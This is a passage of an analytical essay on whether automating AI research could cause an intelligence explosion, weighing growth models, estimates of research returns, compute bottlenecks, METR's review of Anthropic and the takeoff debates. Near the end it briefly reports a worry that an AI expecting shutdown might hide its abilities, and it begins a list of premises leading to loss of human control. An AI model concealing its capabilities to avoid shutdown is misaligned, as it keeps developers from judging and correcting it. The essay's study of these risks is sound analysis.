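The automated workforce would be huge from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The 20 million figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

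Most studies report the ratio r = λ/β instead of the growth exponent p. Either number shows whether growth would accelerate, since both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. But the same r can go with different values of p. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2 but p is 1.25, so growth accelerates more gently. Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent.

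When nobody duplicates effort (λ = 1), r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. At r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes 1.59/2, or about 0.79, times as long as the one before.

| r | p | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | All doublings together, compared with the first |
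|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 2.69 | 1.35 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.4 |

If r is below 1, growth can't keep accelerating, but automation could still cause a large burst of progress before it fades. At r = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes more than 14 times as long as the first. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and AI researchers initially make research ten times as fast. At r = 0.7, efficiency then doubles eight times in about 13 months, a 256-fold gain, and the ninth doubling is the first to take longer than 4.5 months. At the old pace, efficiency would have grown about sevenfold in those 13 months.

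### Estimates of r

If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Thorstad noted that the research needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, a doubling about every ten years. These rates make r about 5.

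The 18-fold figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues examined chips, crops, medicines and the American economy as a whole. They found research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. For the whole economy they estimated a β of about 3, which gives an r of about a third if nobody duplicates effort. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't tell us whether r is above or below 1.

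These figures don't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which buy equipment as well as labour. A software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips adds only labour, so its r is lower.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the framework to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They reviewed earlier estimates of how much research had improved AI algorithms and argued that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three subfields of AI, measuring research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central values of r, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09,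 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what these values would imply. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31% and takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take 17 months in total. AI would then progress as much in about five weeks as it does now in a year.

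The average λ of 1.40 is strange, because Jones's λ is supposed to represent duplicated effort and can't exceed 1. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The effect on the result is fairly small, because data from a period of steady growth mainly determine the ratio of λ to β. If we keep that ratio and set λ to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17.

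A more serious worry is how long r can stay so high. The calculation requires software efficiency to rise about 360-fold without r falling. The computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so the calculation fits about six years of such gains into a year and a half. It also leads to a vertical asymptote less than two months after the tenfold mark, which Chan and colleagues say is physically impossible. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

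The historical data may also overstate r. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some algorithms work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with plenty of computing power than with little. An estimate that credits researchers with all of its benefit will be too high for a future in which computing power stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers the possible reply that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

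Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have lately been important. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. And they measure how efficiently companies train models, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the models run. Overall, the evidence makes an r above 1 somewhat more likely than not, but is too weak to support a figure such as 17 months.

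### What could hold research back

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and most tests are training runs on expensive chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If labour and computing power are substitutes, millions of AI researchers could manage with fewer or smaller experiments by thinking harder about each. If they are complements, the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

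In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily researchers and chips can replace each other, based on how leading AI companies changed their mix of the two as prices changed. In one version of their model, the two substitute for each other easily. In another, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they are complements. The data covered too few companies and years to determine which version was right.

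More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given size. But it can also train a final model with twice the effective compute, so each experiment has to be twice as large to be as informative, and the number of experiments stays the same. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, which is evidence against this requirement. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

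Data could run short too. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can verify. This method also suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether the result improves. It would yield much less in biology and other fields that depend on slow or costly measurements.

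As Thorstad argued, tasks that resist automation limit the speed of the whole process, but this limit can rise. If the share of the work that AI can't do shrinks from a tenth to a twentieth the next year and a fortieth the year after, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to 20-fold and then 40-fold. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which automating both software and hardware fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. There is hardly any data on how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

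AI can also run out of easy improvements in the parts of the process where it helps most. Suppose training a model involves two equally costly steps and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost can then fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this limit to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step. They give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, AI can at most double its speed.

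The last of the main obstacles is the length of training runs, which can take three months or more. Any improvement that needs a new model takes at least as long as the run. More efficient training would shorten the runs, and developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. Nobody knows how much progress they can make this way between full runs.

### How strong the loop is now

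Estimates of r describe what would happen after AI takes over research completely, but in 2026 it does only some of the work. Anthropic reports that AI's share of the code the company approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that Claude carried out 26% of its research work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected such evidence, found that Claude Mythos Preview had made better choices than human researchers in 64% of a set of research decisions, compared with 50% for the previous year's models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

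None of these numbers says whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists of whom several work at METR or Epoch AI, propose a test. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. That depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- the return to research, which is like r but counts all research inputs, including experiments. They set it at 1, because research effort and software efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year.
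- the gain in ability from better software. When efficiency rises 2.7-fold, a model scores about 6.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- the gain in research effort from each additional ECI point, which nobody has measured properly.

The product has to exceed 1. If the first quantity is 1, the 6.5 extra points must in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

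Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point is probably rising.

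The threshold is uncertain because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table repeats the calculation for four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Annual gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
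| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the 9% figure would already be enough. If research effort has recently grown more than threefold, as OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests, all the thresholds are higher.

The fourfold gain is also almost certainly too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, it would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included, which Redwood Research considers very unlikely. In a July note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the additional code were as valuable as the old, they would be 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive.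 If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job, which would reduce the estimate further. A gain of 2.5 times over the same 16 points is only 6% per point.

Evidence from outside the laboratories points to smaller gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value AI helped them create, and the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Such self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI helps. In METR's controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up, but they took 19% longer with it. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger,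 because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out.

### The sceptical case

Naam is more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues. In a guest post on the Noahpinion blog, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas their central figures of 9% and 15% imply about 1.7 times.

Naam's most concrete evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models performed on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success at a task length of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, its 80% time horizon should have been about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks aren't the same. He also notes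 that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in research shows no tasks that AI completed fully autonomously.

This is good evidence that full automation of AI research isn't imminent. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up that research, since an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher much of the day. The success rate could also stay flat while models improve, if staff give better models harder work.

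Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose economic case Noahpinion summarises, find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Bloom's figures for chips show that this is compatible with an r well above 1.

Anthropic's own estimates were also cautious for a while. When Mythos Preview turned out much better than the trend, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. According to a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it had interviewed the people involved, and they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models of the time. Its later estimates of how much faster its models were improving stayed below a doubling, at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times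 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### METR's report on Anthropic

For METR's November 2026 assessment, its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. They guessed that AI accounted for most, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration, while other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

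If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The company's staff reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. Either the staff overestimated the effect, or shortages of computing power and other limits offset most of their gains.

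The doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on choices in the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. That lower figure may mean that tests understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of its acceleration is an artefact of those tests.

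Faster progress also has an older explanation. Epoch AI found in April that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, and it attributed this to reasoning models, whose scores had jumped once and then risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. That change began before most of METR's baseline period, so it can't easily account for a further doubling after October 2025. But it does show that a new training method can sharply speed up progress without AI systems helping with the research.

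METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the following twelve months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap.

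The redactions matter less for one other finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. METR compared the public report with the private version, so its claim is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion.

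METR's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, though the two now appear on opposite sides of the argument. A doubled pace shows that AI is contributing a lot, but Anthropic was also buying more chips throughout, and the economists' test concerns what would happen if such inputs stopped growing. AI could double the pace of research once without providing enough extra help to offset the growing difficulty of later advances. In a July note on their paper (METR, 2026), Cunningham, who works at METR, and Whitfill wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

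Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects a singularity. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he argues, a persistent system that can connect ideas from many areas finds much that people have missed, and a computer can check the answers. He estimates that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person. Since it can also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much as a human one.

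The comparison holds insofar as both proofs and training methods can be checked. But a computer can verify a formal proof quickly, while testing a training method at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Fifty times as much work would bring far less than fifty times as much progress if the researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments. Patel's forecast, like Whitfill and Wu's two models, therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, which is still unknown.

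### Data that would decide the dispute

AI companies already have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With the first two, researchers could estimate the return to research instead of guessing that it is 1, and could see which row of the table above is closest to the truth.

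Measuring the gain in research effort per ECI point requires an experiment. A company could randomly assign successive models to research teams and compare the results of whole projects, rather than lines of code or opinions. If a model one point better on the ECI raised output by clearly more than 15%, the economists' central estimate would imply a self-sustaining loop. A gain of 2% or 3% would support Naam's position.

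To learn whether chips are the bottleneck, a company could also vary how much labour and computing power each team receives. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents instead of extra people. The company could more cheaply ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they said that more researchers would hardly help without more chips, a workforce of 20 million AI researchers would add much less than one would expect from its size.

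## Sudden jumps and steep slopes

All the growth equations above produce smooth curves. Even a hyperbola passes through every intermediate value on its way to infinity. A discontinuity is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, so its size depends on how fast the trend was moving before. A new version of a technology that is twice as good represents 35 years of progress if the technology had been improving by 2% a year, but only one month if it had been doubling every month.

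Arguments based on drawn curves often treat steep growth as if it were a sudden jump. Tim Urban's cartoon curve covers centuries of human progress, but in his story one machine becomes superintelligent within hours. The curve could be right even if that story is wrong. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* distinguishes fast growth from a sudden jump in the case of self-improvement. Each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the last, so the loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, although a fast enough loop would look much like one to people at the time. On a smooth curve there is always a slightly weaker predecessor to learn from, even if only briefly.

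### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that raises the record to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. The group counted discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large".

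It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of them had at least one step equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a hundred or more. In all, 63 events produced 88 steps. Many of these steps were in records too sparse to show the earlier trend clearly, and only ten events produced a large step away from a clear trend. The table lists seven of the ten.

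| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
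| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these steps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none counted towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected years of gains in speed all at once. A ballistic missile flies unpowered most of the way, so it can't reach another continent unless it is extremely fast. Anyone who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on recent discoveries in physics. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun existed because somebody wanted to build something extreme. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it and lost money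 for years, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

Whether a step counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure and the curve the analyst extends. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern* with the trend in British warship sizes, which grew roughly along a hyperbola with an asymptote in the late 1860s. Extending that hyperbola puts the ship only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend, not 400.

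Jumps and changes of slope also tend to occur together. The rate of progress changed sharply in about 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its totals are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends it checked contained a jump of ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition around AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

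### One big insight or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson expects a steep slope, since his growth modes suggested an economy that doubles in days, but he has long denied that one project will jump ahead of everyone else. *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes an early version of his argument. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. That is far from true, so he concluded that progress depends on many little insights that take years to absorb.

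Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2008, in essays they and colleagues later published together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention made the next one possible and there was no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in between a few hours and a few years. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture, and then improve very quickly.

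In notes on a conversation with Hanson, Open Philanthropy (2016) gave a good reply to the argument from complexity. A small number of insights might let an AI learn quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished system would be complicated, but simple learning methods would have produced it. This describes today's language models fairly well. A training method that can be written out in a few pages produced systems that can translate, program and prove theorems.

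Hanson was closer to right about the path. The abilities arrived over several years, and each generation needed far more computing power than the last. They came from companies that employ thousands of people, not from a small team with tiny resources.

### Christiano's test

Bostrom classified takeoffs by length. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But it is often unclear when a takeoff would begin or end. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

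Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes it as much faster than in any mainstream view.

Christiano expects somebody to build a worse version of a very powerful AI first and change the world with it. A worse version of something is easier to build, and in this case it would have almost as big an impact. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

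Christiano also expects investment to leave fewer opportunities for sudden jumps. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about DeepMind's Go programs, which Yudkowsky cites as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that large leaps are easier where few people have spent much money, as was true of Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. In a follow-up by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the size of the jump in Go. He expected that by the time AI could transform the world, any newcomer would face an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said that investment and revenue on that scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, which isn't yet trillions but is much closer to what Christiano described.

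The test measures how steep growth is, not whether it is discontinuous. A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rose from about 1% to 100% of human output, which roughly doubled the total. Growth in human output takes the total past double, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

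If AI output grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 12.5% to 125% of human output. Before that year, AI had added only an eighth to the total, so there was no earlier four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. Yet AI output grew at a constant percentage rate, without a jump.

Yudkowsky objects that world output is the wrong thing to watch, because governments can keep useful AI out of the economy for years. He expects output to stay on its trend until AI abruptly ends the world. On that view, even smooth progress in AI could fail Christiano's test, because the rules on self-driving cars or housing change more slowly than the technology. World output is still growing at about 3% a year, so the test has no result yet.

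Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question to bet on, whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour. But Google DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point in 2024, so the result came early but was not a sudden jump.

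### The ape analogy

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the short evolutionary distance between apes and people. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years without producing much technology, but within about seven million years of splitting from chimpanzees, one lineage had built spacecraft. Astral Codex Ten estimates that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and that humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, yet only the second increase transformed the planet. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can turn a mind that handles a few tasks into one that handles nearly all of them, and that AI developers could find such a change by accident.

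Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, and no later discovery should produce a large jump.

The AI Impacts data give this answer some support. The group separated trends in incidental features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from trends in how well the product did its main job. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six performance trends had two in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction expected from Christiano's argument.

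Christiano's answer is weaker for language models because of how companies build them. Most of the computation has gone into training them to predict text, and skills such as translation first appeared as by-products. Such skills can appear suddenly for the same reason human technology did. But once developers notice a valuable skill, they train for it directly, and Christiano's argument then applies.

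Timing is also a problem for the analogy. Astral Codex Ten compares the seven million years between apes and modern humans with the 500 million since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. That would be a steep slope, but it would leave time for intermediate systems, just as there was time for *Homo erectus*. The comparison is forced, as its author admits, but it doesn't support an overnight jump.

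People with modern brains also lived without farming for most of their history, well over 200,000 years. AI Impacts suggests that the human advantage may come less from individual intelligence than from language and the sharing of discoveries. If so, we can learn little from the ape record about what a slightly better brain can do alone. Chollet makes a similar point about civilisation, and the same reply applies, since AI wouldn't need to wait as long.

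Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) for studying how much each investment in intelligence increases ability. This is better than choosing between the analogies of apes and steam engines, and it requires returning to the disputed estimates of returns to research.

### A threshold in self-improvement

Yudkowsky's other argument for a jump comes from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each neutron releases an average number of others in the next generation. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations one neutron has almost certainly left no descendants. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows, and after the same number of generations one neutron has become about 22,000 on average. He thinks self-improvement could work the same way, with a slightly too weak AI making a few improvements and stopping, and a slightly stronger one continuing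 without limit.

The arithmetic is right, and the economists' test for a self-sustaining loop has the same form, with a threshold of 1. But moving just past the threshold changes the eventual outcome while barely changing the speed. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That is a short time for neutrons, whose generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but it is 58 years if a generation of AI takes a month. A sudden explosion would require the multiplication factor to jump well above 1 or the generation time to fall sharply.

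Christiano replied that AI which is great at improving itself will come after AI which is mediocre at it. He expected machines to overtake humans at AI research when the two were about equally fast and a doubling still took around a year. Yudkowsky called this another appeal to smoothness. He wrote that the mediocre version might precede the great one by a month or an hour, since people went from being poor at improving their own thinking to building AI in 10,000 years, a short time by evolutionary standards.

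So far the mediocre stage has lasted years. In 2021 Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. This fairly describes the years since, in which AI went from suggesting lines of code to writing most of the code at Anthropic. It doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, but anyone who predicts one now has to explain why so many partial forms of automation came first.

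### Jumps in the data of 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no jump at its most recent record. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, a rise of 4.5 points in 86 days. At the trend of about 15 points a year, the rise would have been 3.5 points. The extra point equals less than a month of progress and is about the size of the changes when Epoch AI re-estimates the index.

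AI Impacts' discontinuity thresholds are almost impossible to reach in a field that moves this fast. Ten years of progress on the ECI would be 150 points, four times the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra. For METR's time horizon, ten years of doubling every 131 days would take a model from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take more than a million working years. A jump worth one year of progress would be enormous in practice but wouldn't count, so the lack of ten-year discontinuities in AI is much less reassuring than it sounds.

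In ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC-AGI tests, the player must work out the rules and goals of small unfamiliar games. People can solve every game, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, less than six months after the test's release. Both models were tested with the same standard software around them.

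The test was new, so there was no earlier trend to measure a discontinuity against. In log-odds, the score rose 4.5 units in the four months to July and 1.4 units in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores can't establish a straight line, and either period could contain a sudden jump, but the scores are consistent with steep, steady progress. The index combines many tests, while a single test can go from nearly impossible to mostly solved over a narrow range of ability.

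### Pass-or-fail scores

The scoring method alone can make progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, the model gets each digit right with the same probability, and the answer earns credit only if all ten digits are correct.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
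| 99% | 90% |

The model seems to learn nothing as its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, then seems to learn arithmetic all at once as that accuracy rises from 80% to 99%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo examined reports of "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. They found that most of these cases came from scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also produced false jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

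Jason Wei, who led the best-known paper on emergent abilities, replied that people often need an exact answer, and that a nearly correct sum is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models did no better than chance until their text-prediction error fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. Harsh scoring therefore explains many apparent jumps, but not all.

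In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, a commenter showed that the GPT models mostly continued an old trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have used the perplexity scores to predict when a model would become useful. Christiano responded by asking for a better measure, such as the money people pay for AI's work, and he was willing to predict smooth progress on that too.

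If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row, raising its reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its success rate from 37% to 90%. An employer would see a sudden change, as happened with the record for crossing the Atlantic when aircraft gained enough range. A forecaster who had tracked the agent's reliability per step and knew how many steps the job required could have predicted it.

### Steps that outsiders can't see

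Public charts plot model releases, which can create false jumps and hide real ones. If a company's models improve by 1.25 ECI points every month but it releases only one a year, outsiders see a jump of 15 points. If a company gains 15 points overnight, keeps that model for its own research and releases weaker versions that gain five points every four months, outsiders see a steady trend of 15 points a year.

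Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, shows the difficulty. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared at a surprisingly high level compared with the coding assistants people could already use, and said he wasn't comparing it with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano was thinking of the models themselves, which improved continuously as OpenAI made them larger. They could both be right, because they were describing different series.

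Outsiders likewise know of the steeper trend in Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company let METR examine them. If developers published the date and score of each internal model, even a year late, outsiders could at least tell past jumps in ability from past delays in release. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that expected people to shut it down might conceal its abilities, in which case even the developer's own chart would look smooth.

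## From fast progress to loss of human control

Good's claim about a last invention held only if the ultraintelligent machine was docile. His argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect docility, and the growth equations have no term for it. Getting from fast progress to a loss of human control takes four premises:

1. AI progress outruns the speed at which people can test AI systems and correct their faults.
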